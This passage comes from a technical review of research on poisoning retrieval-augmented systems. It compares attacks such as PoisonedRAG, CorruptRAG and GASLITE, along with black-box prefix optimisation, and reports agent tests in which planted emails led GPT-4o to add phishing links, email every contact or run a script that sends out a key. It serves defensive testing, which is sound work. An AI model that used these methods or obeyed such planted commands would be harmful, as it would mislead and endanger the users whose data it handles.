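| Arctic | Cosine | 41.8 | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | Cosine | 41.8 | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 38.8 | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
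| mMPNet | Dot product | 40.7 | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 41.2 | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 36.5 | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 39.7 | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

A retriever's search quality is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Contriever-MS and aMPNet differ by only one point on search benchmarks, but an attack on one topic succeeded almost every time against Contriever-MS and about a quarter of the time against aMPNet.

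The number of questions an attacker wants to reach also matters. When the attacker knew the exact question, one passage ranked first every time for all nine encoders. When the attacker targeted a whole topic, one passage reached the top ten for 5% to nearly 100% of questions, depending on the encoder. When the attacker targeted questions on any topic, even 100 passages had little effect on most cosine encoders. A company is therefore more exposed on predictable questions, such as how to clear a paper jam, than on the full range of questions its staff might ask.

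Ben-Tov and Sharif checked whether the topic attacks depended on test questions closely resembling the attacker's sample. On the 30% of questions least like that sample, success fell from 64% to 57% for the iPhone and from 72% to 59% for mortgages, so the attacks clearly worked on more than close paraphrases.

They also tested a subject with strong competition. They added 200 passages promoting real phone brands, including direct answers to buyers' questions, and then planted ten passages for an invented brand. Plain copies of an advertisement never reached E5's top ten, but optimised versions reached it for 76% of unseen questions. That is roughly as often as text mentioning the iPhone, which appears in about 115,000 passages of the corpus.

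Attackers may not need real users' questions either. Li and colleagues optimised their planted passages against the corpus's own passages, and planted only 0.01% of each corpus's size, about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA. The top-20 success rate was over 80% for both versions of Contriever, while the two DPR encoders and Dragon+ were barely affected. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a language model to write sample questions about a topic, and their attack sometimes worked about as well as it did with real questions.

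Most of these encoders are small models from before 2024. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested three newer ones that ranked highly on public benchmarks. With ten passages on one topic, the top-ten success rate was 53% for GTE-ModernBERT, 43% for Qwen3-Embedding and 20% for Stella. When the attacker knew the exact question, one passage reached the top ten every time for all three.

Qwen3-Embedding and Stella are built on large language models, so a newer and larger base does not by itself stop the attack. Stella's rate is lower than any in the table, but Ben-Tov and Sharif believe a version of GASLITE tuned for larger models would do better against it, so the low rate may be due as much to the optimiser's limits as to the encoder's strength.

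### What a tester can do with the weights

An operator choosing an encoder can run the same white-box attack on each candidate, using its own corpus and a separate set of real questions for testing. The published rates are only a rough guide, because an attack passage faces different competition in a help desk's 40,000 chunks than in a collection of 8.8 million, and because the help desk passes only five chunks to the model. The test should also use the real submission form, since any fields the ticket software adds will change the passage's embedding.

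A high success rate shows that a suitable text exists and that a known method can find it. A low rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the optimiser. On one topic with one passage, the method of Zhong and colleagues succeeded on 17% of questions against E5, and GASLITE succeeded on 43%. Testing E5 with only the first method would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

For 100 passages on any topic, an attacker who matched the simulated vectors exactly could raise aMPNet's rate only from 0.5% to 1.1%, so its resistance comes from the geometry of its embedding space. Arctic's rate could rise from 18.6% to 81.1%. Its low rate against real text depends on how hard it is to find the right words, and a better optimiser might find them.

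These rates don't measure an outsider's chance of success, because the tester starts with the weights. An outsider has to know which encoder the operator uses or find passages that work on several, and the transfer results suggest that the second option is difficult with these methods. However, Ben-Tov and Sharif found some transfer between related encoders, such as E5 and Arctic, which is built on E5. Fine-tuning a public encoder therefore doesn't reliably keep out passages optimised on the original.

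When an operator uses a public encoder unchanged, the tester has much less of an advantage over an outsider. One such encoder, MiniLM, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025 and is the default in OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that can search a user's documents. An outsider who learns which application a company runs may therefore be able to guess the encoder.

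## What changes when the tester lacks the retriever's weights

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a company runs can't compute a gradient through it, and passages optimised on the wrong encoder rarely work. But an attacker who knows what question somebody will ask can start the planted text with that question, which takes much less work. Several studies have run the same attack with and without the retriever's weights, and when the attacker knew the question, the weights usually made little difference.

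### One text in two parts

In PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, each planted text must meet a retrieval condition and a generation condition for one target question. The generation condition requires a language model reading only that text to give the false answer. This only approximates the attacker's aim, because the model in the target system will usually read other texts as well.

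Each planted text $P$ joins a retrieval text $S$ to a payload $I$. To make the payload, the attacker has a language model write about 30 words in support of the false answer, then asks the target question with that passage as the only context. If the answer isn't the false one, the model writes another passage, up to 50 times. This took one to three attempts on average. The attacker never contacts the target system, so this step is the same with or without the retriever's weights.

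Only the retrieval text differs. Without the weights, the attacker copies the target question $Q$, on the reasoning that nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself. With the weights, the attacker starts from the question and uses HotFlip, the token-swapping method described earlier, to look for something even closer:

$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \text{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

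Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and stored texts, and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The encoder embeds the payload along with the retrieval text, so even an exact copy of the question doesn't match it perfectly. HotFlip took about 26 seconds per text, while copying takes almost no time. A copied question also looks ordinary, since many help pages consist of a question followed by its answer.

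### Similar results at both levels of access

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions in each of three collections, planting five texts per question. The retriever, Contriever, ranked texts by dot product and passed the top five to PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available. Because the number of planted texts per question equals the number retrieved, the paper's retrieval score is the share of retrieved texts that were planted.

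| Collection | Stored texts | Places taken, question copied | Places taken, weights used | False answer given, question copied | False answer given, weights used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 94% | 91% | 90% |

Copying the question already filled most of the retrieval places, so the optimiser could add little. The weights also can't help meet the generation condition, and using them may make it harder to meet. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's swaps slightly damage the text's meaning, and that an intact question helps the model connect the payload to what the user asked.

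The baselines show what each part contributes. Each cell of the next table gives the share of places taken, then the share of questions that got the false answer.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| Payload only | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| Question and payload | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

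Passages that contain only a copy of the question fill every retrieval slot, but the attack almost never succeeds. The payload alone does surprisingly well because a passage that answers a question tends to resemble it. On HotpotQA, adding the copied question to the payload did not improve the attack.

Copying the question into the planted text also works across encoders. On Natural Questions, the planted texts took 96% to 98% of the places with Contriever, Contriever-MS and ANCE, so the attacker doesn't need to find out which encoder the operator uses.

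In one test on MS MARCO, with cosine similarity in place of the dot product, texts optimised using the weights did worse than copied questions, taking 76% of the places compared with 93%. A search that starts from the question and keeps only improvements shouldn't end up below its starting point. The optimiser was probably still maximising the dot product. If so, the result reflects a mismatch in the experiment, not a limit of white-box access.

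### What later reruns found

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five question-answering datasets and ten expanded versions of them. The default setup retrieved the top five texts using Contriever with cosine similarity and generated answers with GPT-4o-mini.

A rerun of PoisonedRAG with the original code produced much lower success rates than the original paper reported. On Natural Questions, the false answer appeared for 62% of questions when the planted texts included a copy of the question and 64% when they were built using the retriever's weights, compared with 97% for both in the original paper. Planted texts still took 96% of the retrieved places in both versions, so retrieval did not cause the drop.

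Most of the drop came from the payloads, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in the rerun. It often failed to produce a convincing one within the allowed number of attempts. The following results on Natural Questions are from tests that changed only the model that wrote the payloads.

| Model that wrote the payloads | False answer given, question copied | False answer given, weights used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 64% |
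| GPT-4.1-mini | 73% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 86% |

Using a better writer raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, while having the retriever's weights never changed it by more than two points. The attacker can choose the writer without access to the target, so a tester who uses a weak one will underestimate the risk.

The same experiments suggest that optimised wording can weaken an attack. When GPT-4 answered the questions, the white-box version did 8 to 17 points worse than the copied question, depending on the writer, although the retriever returned both about equally often.

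Across the benchmark, attacks with more access to the retriever are not consistently more successful. The table averages the published results over the five original datasets for six attacks that aim at a chosen answer. The first attack plants a direct instruction instead of false evidence. The last uses AGGD, the search method by Su, Nakov and Cardie, to generate its retrieval text.

| Attack | Access to the retriever | Places taken | Chosen answer given |
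|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction, optimised retrieval text | Weights | 92% | 97% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | None | 97% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | None | 86% | 90% |
| PoisonedRAG, question copied | None | 96% | 76% |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised retrieval text | Weights | 94% | 76% |
| AGGD | Weights | 84% | 71% |

The planted instruction works almost as well without the retriever's weights. A version that copies the question succeeded on 94% of Natural Questions and 99% of HotpotQA, compared with 97% and 100% for the version optimised with the weights. The best and worst attacks both use the weights, so the ranking of attacks depends much more on the payload than on access to the weights.

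### When true texts also match the question

Most target questions in the original Natural Questions collection retrieve only one text that supports the right answer, so planted texts face little competition. For the expanded datasets, Zhang, Xin and colleagues added either five or 30 true texts per target question, each beginning with the target question, as the planted texts did.

With five true texts and five false ones, the false texts filled 48% of the places on Natural Questions, close to the 50% expected by chance. With 30 true texts, they filled 19%, compared with the 14% expected by chance. PoisonedRAG's success rate with a copied question fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%.

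In this benchmark, the white-box attack adds little over copying the question, although an optimised text could in principle score higher. On average over the five datasets, the optimised texts took 49% of the places against five true texts, and the copied questions took 50%. Against 30 true texts, the figures were 22% and 20%. The small difference is probably due to the optimiser, since Ben-Tov and Sharif's stronger search method always reached first place when it had the exact question. A better white-box attack might therefore win far more places.

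The drop in success is also hard for an operator to reproduce, because the researchers knew which 100 questions the attacker had chosen and wrote true texts for exactly those. An operator could do this for its most common questions, but an attacker can choose an obscure one.

The benchmark also covers six more elaborate designs, and PoisonedRAG's texts kept working in many of them. FLARE was an exception because it lets the model answer first and searches only when its confidence is low. Attacks also did worse in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites the user's last message before searching. The researchers attribute this to the rewriting, since the retriever no longer receives the question the attacker copied.

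Access to the retriever's weights also made little difference against defences. On Natural Questions, the two versions of PoisonedRAG had success rates within three points of each other under each of the seven defences. Under five of them, the copied-question version succeeded 57% to 62% of the time. RobustRAG, which gets a separate answer from each retrieved text and combines them, reduced that rate to 31%. TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved texts and filters out suspicious ones, reduced it to 5%, but it often discarded all five texts even when every one was harmless.

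### One planted text instead of five

Five planted texts can fill the top five retrieval results, so the model sees no others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed only one planted text per question. They first reran PoisonedRAG under this limit, both with and without access to the retriever's weights, using Contriever as the retriever and the dot product as the similarity measure.

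The single text reached the top five for at least 97% of questions on every dataset, and having the weights raised that rate by at most one point. The rate of false answers varied far more. In 12 comparisons across three datasets and four answering models, the white-box version did better in three and worse in nine. The differences ranged from 21 points better, with GPT-3.5-turbo on Natural Questions, to 17 points worse, with GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA. Because retrieval barely changed, these differences must come mostly from how the models read the altered text and from chance.

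CorruptRAG, the paper's own attack, also copies the question but changes the payload. The planted text states that the correct answer is out of date and the false one is current. In the AS version, the attacker fills in a fixed template, which a language model then rewrites as ordinary prose in the AK version. The table gives the results on Natural Questions.

| Attack with one planted text | Reached the top five | False answer, GPT-4o-mini | False answer, GPT-4o |
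|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, question copied | 99% | 69% | 52% |
| PoisonedRAG, weights used | 100% | 67% | 56% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 98% | 97% | 89% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 98% | 95% | 85% |

A better payload, written without any access to the retriever, succeeded where using the retriever's weights had not. But the attacker needs to know the correct answer as well as the question. The answer is easy to find for public facts, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest asking the target system for it beforehand. An outsider may not be able to query a company's internal assistant this way.

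CorruptRAG's resistance to true texts is less certain. In the original paper, its AS version still succeeded on 80% of questions after the researchers added correct texts to the corpus, but in the benchmark, adding five true texts per question cut its success from 89% to 14%. The benchmark's true texts all began with the target question and left CorruptRAG-AS only 7% of the retrieved places, so the attack probably failed there because the retriever no longer returned it.

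### Using a substitute encoder

*Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes TPARAG, an attack meant to lower the chance of a correct answer rather than produce a particular false one. The attacker uses a small open language model to rewrite a true passage so that it no longer supports the right answer, and records the model's alternative tokens at each position. The attacker then swaps in some of these alternatives, mainly in names, dates or other items of the same type as the answer. Versions too unlike the question are discarded, and the attacker keeps the one from which the small model is least likely to answer correctly.

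An attacker who has the retriever's weights measures similarity with the target's own encoder, while one who lacks them uses Sentence-BERT, a public encoder. The researchers tested both versions on 100 questions per dataset, with Contriever as the retriever, GPT-4o as the answering model, and four small models as the writer. The figures below are averages across the four writers.

| Dataset | Closer to the question than the true passage, substitute | Closer, weights used | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, substitute | Correct answers, weights used |
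|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 75% | 96% | 82% | 58% | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 86% | 100% | 97% | 65% | 63% |
| PopQA | 85% | 100% | 92% | 29% | 24% |

Having the retriever's weights made a clear difference to similarity but led to at most five more wrong answers per 100 questions. The similarity figures aren't retrieval rates, because a planted passage can miss the top five even when it is closer to the question than the true passage it replaces, and can enter the top five when it is less close.

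The version with the substitute encoder isn't fully black-box either. It starts from passages that the target's retriever returned, so it would be gray-box in the terms used here. When the small models wrote from the question alone, the attack on Natural Questions became weaker for two of the four models and slightly stronger for the other two.

Li, Zhang and Zhang also reran PoisonedRAG. The white-box version's passages were always closer to the question than the true ones, but GPT-4o still answered 83% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 82% without an attack. That is hard to reconcile with the CorruptRAG paper, which reports that the same model gave the false answer on 56% of questions with only one planted text. Li's team used its own implementation, and weaker payloads may explain the difference.

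### When the attacker doesn't know the question

All the attacks above start from a question that the attacker already knows. Knowing the question makes up for much of what the attacker loses without the weights, because it gives the attacker a text that every encoder places near the target.

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of the user's question. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five times and searched with the new versions. Texts built by copying the original question still made up 83% of the retrieved texts on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 70% on MS MARCO. The false answer appeared for 87%, 93% and 79% of the reworded questions, respectively. The optimised texts were retrieved more often on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, making up 94% and 80% of the results.

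Guessing only the topic is much less useful. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic attacks, passages filled with sample questions almost always failed on unseen questions, while passages optimised with the weights often succeeded. The test differed from PoisonedRAG's, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that white-box access helps most when one text has to match questions the attacker hasn't seen.

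Some attacks try to simplify the problem by targeting only questions that contain a trigger word or phrase. The benchmark includes three such attacks, which all need the retriever's weights and aim to make the assistant refuse to answer. BadRAG and Phantom fix the trigger in advance, and it can be an ordinary word such as a company's name. On Natural Questions with cosine similarity, BadRAG succeeded on 35% of questions containing the trigger and Phantom on none. With the dot product, BadRAG's rate rose to 81% and Phantom's to 97%, which fits the earlier finding that attackers can exploit vector length.

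The third, AgentPoison, succeeded on 99% of these questions even with cosine similarity. However, it optimises the trigger itself, producing a string that ordinary users are unlikely to type. The 99% therefore applies to questions that someone has altered to include that string.

In *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants texts about a question of their own choosing and adds a suffix containing that question to whatever the user asks, for example through a compromised browser plugin or proxy. The attack needs neither the retriever's weights nor advance knowledge of the user's question, and it succeeded 98% of the time on average. The suffix alone succeeded 46% of the time, so a large part of the effect comes from controlling the query, which someone who can only file a ticket or edit a wiki can't do.

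### Comparing the levels of access

The table collects the main results on Natural Questions, except for PIDP-Attack, whose figure is an average over several experiments. For PoisonedRAG's original tests and the benchmark, the retrieval figures are the share of top-five places filled by planted text. For the CorruptRAG paper, they are the share of questions whose planted text reached the top five.

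| Study and attack | Access to the retriever | Texts planted | Knowledge of the question | Retrieval rate | Answer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | None | 5 per question | Exact wording | 96% | 97% |
| Same | Weights | 5 per question | Exact wording | 100% | 97% |
| Same, reworded questions | None | 5 per question | Meaning only | 83% | 87% |
| Same, reworded questions | Weights | 5 per question | Meaning only | 94% | 93% |
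| Zhang, Xin and colleagues, PoisonedRAG rerun | None | 5 per question | Exact wording | 96% | 62% |
| Same | Weights | 5 per question | Exact wording | 96% | 64% |
| Zhang, Xin and colleagues, BadRAG | Weights | 5 per trigger | A trigger word | 37% | 35% (refusals) |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, PoisonedRAG rerun | None | 1 per question | Exact wording | 99% | 69% |
| Same | Weights | 1 per question | Exact wording | 100% | 67% |
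| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, CorruptRAG-AS | None | 1 per question | Exact wording and correct answer | 98% | 97% |
| Li, Zhang and Zhang, TPARAG | None, but sees retrieved passages | 5 per question | Exact wording and correct answer | Not comparable | Correct answers fall from 82% to 58% |
| Same | Weights | 5 per question | Exact wording and correct answer | Not comparable | Correct answers fall from 82% to 58% |
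| Wang and colleagues, PIDP-Attack | None, but alters the query | Usually as many as the system retrieves | None needed | Not comparable | 98% |

The answering models in these studies, from PaLM 2 to GPT-4o, are outdated, so the last column is weak evidence of how a current model would respond. The retrieval rates don't depend on the answering model. They still apply to a system that uses Contriever, but only if the competing passages are similar to those in the studies.

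For the help desk, a tester without the weights can begin by copying one real question about paper jams into the planted note. The tester should then report three retrieval rates: for that exact question, for rewordings of it, and for other questions about paper jams. If the note is retrieved often for the first two groups but rarely for the third, and the company uses a public encoder, a white-box attack is worth trying on the third group.

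## From retrieval to action

Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) include the retrieval step that most injection tests skip. They look for a short retrieval text that gets a planted command into the top five results, then record what an assistant does after reading the command. They never saw a command reach the top five without such a text, probably because a planted command, unlike a false answer, often has nothing to do with the user's question.

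### A search that uses only the embedding model's outputs

The attacker in these experiments knows the target question, plants one text, and can see the embedding model's outputs but not the corpus or any model's weights. Let $q$ be the question, $D$ the payload, and $x$ a short prefix that serves as the retrieval text. With $E$ for the embedding model and $\oplus$ for joining two texts, the attacker wants a prefix that maximises

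$$f(x)=\cos\big(E(q),\,E(x\oplus D)\big)$$

Chang and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which researchers first developed for simulating rare events. The program keeps a table of probabilities, with a row for each of the prefix's ten positions and a column for each vocabulary token. All tokens start out equally likely. The program draws thousands of random prefixes from the table, scores each one together with the payload, and keeps the best. It then raises the probability of the tokens in those prefixes, position by position, and draws again. If "printer" comes first in many of the best prefixes but few of the others, more prefixes in the next batch will start with it.

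A full search sends up to 150,000 drafts to the embedding model. The HotFlip attack by Zhong and colleagues encodes half a million candidate passages and also needs gradients, but it has the harder task of matching one text to many questions.

The search cost 21 cents per target question with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small or Voyage AI's voyage-3.5-lite, and at most 76 cents with Alibaba's text-embedding-v4. With three models that anyone can download, it took between 1.6 and 7.6 minutes on one H100 graphics card. The attacker runs the search from their own account or computer, so the target system's logs don't record it.

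### Why the exact problem is hard

The attacker doesn't know the threshold, so the program searches for the highest score. Chang and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prefix scores above the threshold is NP-hard even when the threshold is known. Their proof uses a simplified embedding model, in which the vector of a joined text is the sum of the vectors of its parts.

The proof builds on a known NP-hard puzzle called subset sum: given a list of whole numbers, do some of them add up to a target $s$? Suppose each token has the vector $(a_i,0)$, where $a_i$ is one of the numbers, the payload has $(0,s)$, and the question has $(s,s)$. If the numbers in a prefix add up to $u$, the planted text has the vector $(u,s)$, and its cosine with the question is

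$$\frac{u+s}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{u^2+s^2}}$$

This equals 1 only when $u=s$. For any other whole number $u$, it is at most $1-\frac{1}{20s^2}$. If the threshold is set at that value, only a prefix that solves the puzzle exceeds it.

For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 8, the threshold is about 0.9992. The tokens for 3 and 5 together give the vector (8, 8), with a cosine of 1. The token for 9 gives (9, 8), with a cosine of 0.9983, just below the threshold. The published proof overlooks prefixes that use a token twice, but the puzzle is still NP-hard when numbers can repeat.

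The NP-hardness result gives operators little protection because it concerns the worst case and its proof needs a threshold very close to 1. In the real collections, the fifth-best clean text often had a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8, so the attacker could succeed with a prefix that was far from perfect.

A second theorem concerns how quickly the search finds a good prefix. It assumes that each token adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other tokens:

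$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)$$

A token that adds more than most others at its position will appear more often among the best prefixes, so its probability grows by some factor each round. If that growth were 50% per round, a token that started at 1 in 30,000 would become near certain after about 25 rounds. The number of rounds therefore grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary's size. The number of samples per round has to grow with $\log(1/\delta)$ to find a prefix within a chosen distance of the best one with probability $1-\delta$.

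Real embedding models violate the assumption, because tokens affect one another's meaning and cosine similarity isn't a sum of separate contributions. Chang and colleagues defend it as an approximation because many models pool their token vectors and are not very sensitive to word order. The theorem helps explain why the search can be fast, but only experiments can show whether the search works on a particular model.

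### How often the command reached the top five

The main retrieval test used the encoder GTE-ModernBERT and 100 questions from each collection, with one planted text per question. The payload told the model to answer "Yes" to every question. Chang and colleagues report these top-five retrieval rates for two prefix lengths.

| Collection | 5-token prefix | 10-token prefix |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 35.3% | 74.0% |
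| ArguAna | 16.6% | 77.5% |
| TREC-COVID | 7.6% | 87.6% |
| FiQA | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| Natural Questions | 48.8% | 98.6% |
| FEVER | 62.4% | 99.8% |
| HotpotQA | 80.4% | 100% |
| DBPedia | 91.4% | 100% |
| SCIDOCS | 78.2% | 100% |
| NFCorpus | 100% | 100% |
| SciFact | 98.6% | 100% |

With 10 tokens, the rate was close to 100% in eight of the 11 collections. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, prefixes of around 15 tokens typically raised it above 80%.

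As the ranking condition predicts, competition from clean texts helps explain which collections resisted the attack. On MS MARCO, the fifth-ranked clean text had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 when it failed. On NFCorpus, where the attack always succeeded, the average was about 0.64. Collection size doesn't explain the resistance, since FEVER was an easier target than TREC-COVID even though it has 5.4 million texts and TREC-COVID has only 171,000.

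The finding that unoptimised payloads never reach the top five applies only to commands. In a separate test with the encoder Contriever, Chang and colleagues planted false evidence about the question. Without any retrieval text, this evidence reached the top five for 56% of questions on Natural Questions, 46% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. A two-token prefix raised the first two rates to 100% and 86%. Someone who plants a relevant falsehood may therefore need little or no optimisation.

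Copying the question did worse than the optimised prefixes in the main test, and reached only about 20% on ArguAna. But the comparison seems to give both methods the same number of tokens, at most 20, and ArguAna questions average 193 words, so an attacker with room for the whole question might do much better.

### Moving the prefix to another model or position

Chang and colleagues also ran the search on eight embedding models, using questions from FiQA. When the attacker optimised the prefix on the target's own model, the retrieval rate was 90% for OpenAI's model and 100% for the other seven. The next table covers prefixes optimised on a different model. All the published rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be with only ten questions, so small differences mean little.

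| Target's embedding model | Average for prefixes built on the other seven models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 91% | 90–100% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 87% | 70–90% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 81% | 70–100% |
| Alibaba text-embedding-v4 | 81% | 60–100% |
| Voyage voyage-3.5-lite | 50% | 30–60% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 46% | 40–60% |
| Contriever-MS | 34% | 20–40% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 20% | 0–30% |

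How well prefixes transferred depended heavily on the target model. The Qwen models retrieved most prefixes built on other models, while OpenAI's model retrieved few. Prefixes built on OpenAI's model, however, worked fairly well on most of the others.

These rates are much higher than the near-zero transfer between encoder families in the HotFlip experiments, possibly because the attacker here knows the question. In Chang and colleagues' published example, most of the prefix consists of words from the question or closely related ones. They still think an attacker probably needs to know the target's embedding model, or at least make a good guess.

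The prefix may also end up later in the text, as it could in the help desk's ticket template. Most models still retrieved the planted text more than half the time when the researchers moved the prefix further into it. But with OpenAI's model, a prefix that succeeded 80% of the time at the start almost never worked after 20 tokens of other text. When the researchers optimised a prefix for the end of the text, it succeeded 60% of the time. An operator therefore can't rely on its template to block the attack if outsiders can learn its format.

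Scattering the ten tokens through the payload gave similarly uneven results. The retrieval rate was still 90% with GTE-ModernBERT, but fell to 22% with Contriever-MS and 6% with OpenAI's model.

### What assistants did with the command

For simple question answering, Chang and colleagues passed the search results to a dozen open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. They counted an attack as successful if the system answered "Yes" only after they had planted the text. Success averaged about 65% across all combinations of model and collection, with individual rates from 10% to 100%. Failures to retrieve the text explain only part of the shortfall, so the results only partly support their conclusion that nearly any model can be reliably hijacked once the command reaches the top-k.

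The email experiments used one person's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a former energy company. Claude Sonnet 4 generated ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask, such as how the company corrects errors in recorded deals. The researchers planted one email for each question. In the single-agent system, one assistant could search the mailbox, list contacts, send email and run Python code. In the multi-agent system, a coordinating agent gave these jobs to specialised agents.

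The table gives GPT-4o's results for each kind of harm. For the "already in context" column, the researchers skipped retrieval and gave the agent the payload directly. Each rate comes from five repetitions of the ten questions.

| Intended effect | Already in context | Question copied | Optimised prefix | Question and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 4% | 14% | 2% | 16% |
| Put a phishing link in a drafted email | 77% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
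| Copy the planted instructions into that email | 1% | 8% | 0% | 18% |
| Email every contact | 100% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| Run a script, single agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Run a script, multi-agent system | 58% | 56% | 72% | 80% |

The script read a dummy file standing in for a private login key and sent its contents to a test address. A single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the script, but the multi-agent system ran it in up to 80% of trials.

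Chang and colleagues suggest that dividing the work among agents removed the context needed to recognise the danger. The agent that ran the code saw only a request from a teammate, not the email or the user's question. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because the two systems used different software and the researchers reworded the payload for the multi-agent version to name the agent that should run the script.

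Retrieval explains less of the table than the paper's emphasis on it might suggest. Copying the question put the email in the top five every time for all the tasks except drafting an email, where the rate was 56%. The agents tend to rewrite a question before searching, which probably hurt the copied version on that task, and the optimised prefix raised the rate to 100%. In the multi-agent system, all three kinds of planted email always reached the top five, so the increase there from 56% to 80% must come from chance or from how the agents read the different texts.

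GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, behaved differently. As a single agent, it ran the script in 4% of trials when the payload was already in context, but in 18% to 26% when it retrieved the planted email. It copied the instructions into an email more often when the payload was in context (83%) than when it came through retrieval (46% to 64%). A test that skips retrieval can therefore underestimate or overestimate these rates, partly because the retrieval text changes what the model reads.

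The sample was only ten questions from one mailbox, and repeating them five times added no variety. The attacker also knew each question in advance. Chang and colleagues did not test hybrid search or reranking, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They tested three simple defences at the retrieval stage, but each had little effect or failed once the attacker adapted. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so the experiments are better evidence about how retrieval and agents interact than about how often a current assistant would run such a script.

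### Lower success in an earlier study

An earlier end-to-end study, *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024), found much lower success rates. It tested planted falsehoods on 119 questions, with a knowledge base of about 3,100 Wikipedia documents. The attacker knew roughly what a user would ask but not the exact wording, so GPT-4 reworded every question before the test. The default system passed six chunks to Llama 3 8B.

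For each question, the attacker planted one document containing a false answer. Some documents had no text added to aid retrieval. Others had a copy of the question, a sentence written by a language model to connect the question to the document (a method called IDEM), or text optimised with gradients on a substitute model (PAT). De Stefano and colleagues put responses that gave both the true and the false answer in a separate category.

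| Retrieval text and its position | False answer only | Both answers | Planted chunks among the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 18.5% | 1.9 |
| PAT, just before the false answer | 24.4% | 17.6% | 2.1 |
| IDEM, just before the false answer | 37.0% | 16.0% | 2.5 |
| Copied question, start of document | 23.5% | 19.3% | 2.0 |
| Copied question, just before the false answer | 38.7% | 19.3% | 2.6 |

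The best attacks made the system give only the false answer for about 40% of questions, or close to 60% counting responses that gave both the false and correct answers. Position mattered because chunking could separate a question copied to the start of a document from the false answer.

Chang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that simple retrieval tricks lead to low end-to-end success. But the last column suggests that retrieval wasn't the main obstacle. Even without any retrieval text, the planted document supplied nearly two of the six chunks on average. Llama 3 often gave the true answer even when the retrieved chunks contained the false one, and De Stefano and colleagues themselves describe the language model as the last line of defence.

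The two studies therefore measure different difficulties, so the gap between 40% and 80% doesn't show that attacks improved by that amount between 2024 and 2026. A relevant falsehood is easy to retrieve, but the model also reads true passages that compete with it. The clean texts contain no command to compete with an irrelevant one, but such a command is hard to retrieve without help.

*Rag 'n Roll* also covers some settings missing from the email experiments. De Stefano and colleagues varied the chunk size, number of chunks, retriever and reranker, and included keyword and hybrid search. Most changes affected the attacks only slightly. One reranker seemed to reduce their success, but it also halved the share of correct answers when there was no attack. These results don't show how hybrid search would handle an optimised prefix, because a copied question matches keywords as well as meaning.

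The researchers then combined the settings that had looked most resistant, including GPT-4 as the answering model and 12 chunks instead of six. The system gave far fewer mixed answers, but the rate of purely false ones still ranged from 17% to 43%. A small language model had rewritten the most successful document to rank well and make the false answer prominent. That document supplied 2.7 chunks, compared with 3.9 for the version with a copied question, yet produced more false answers. Clear presentation seems to have helped more than additional places in the search results.

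More true documents also made the attack less successful. In a test on 20 questions, six unoptimised false documents succeeded about 60% of the time against one true document and about 45% against four. This is consistent with the later benchmark, where true texts reduced PoisonedRAG's success more.

### Planting records in an agent's memory

A planted text that an assistant saves to its memory can affect people who never open the document it came from. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the process with two operations:

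$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the full record of the session, and $x_t$ is the user's request. At the end of a session, the update $U$ extracts, merges or rewrites what the agent should remember. Before a session starts, the retrieval step $\rho$ selects stored material $c_t$ related to $x_t$.

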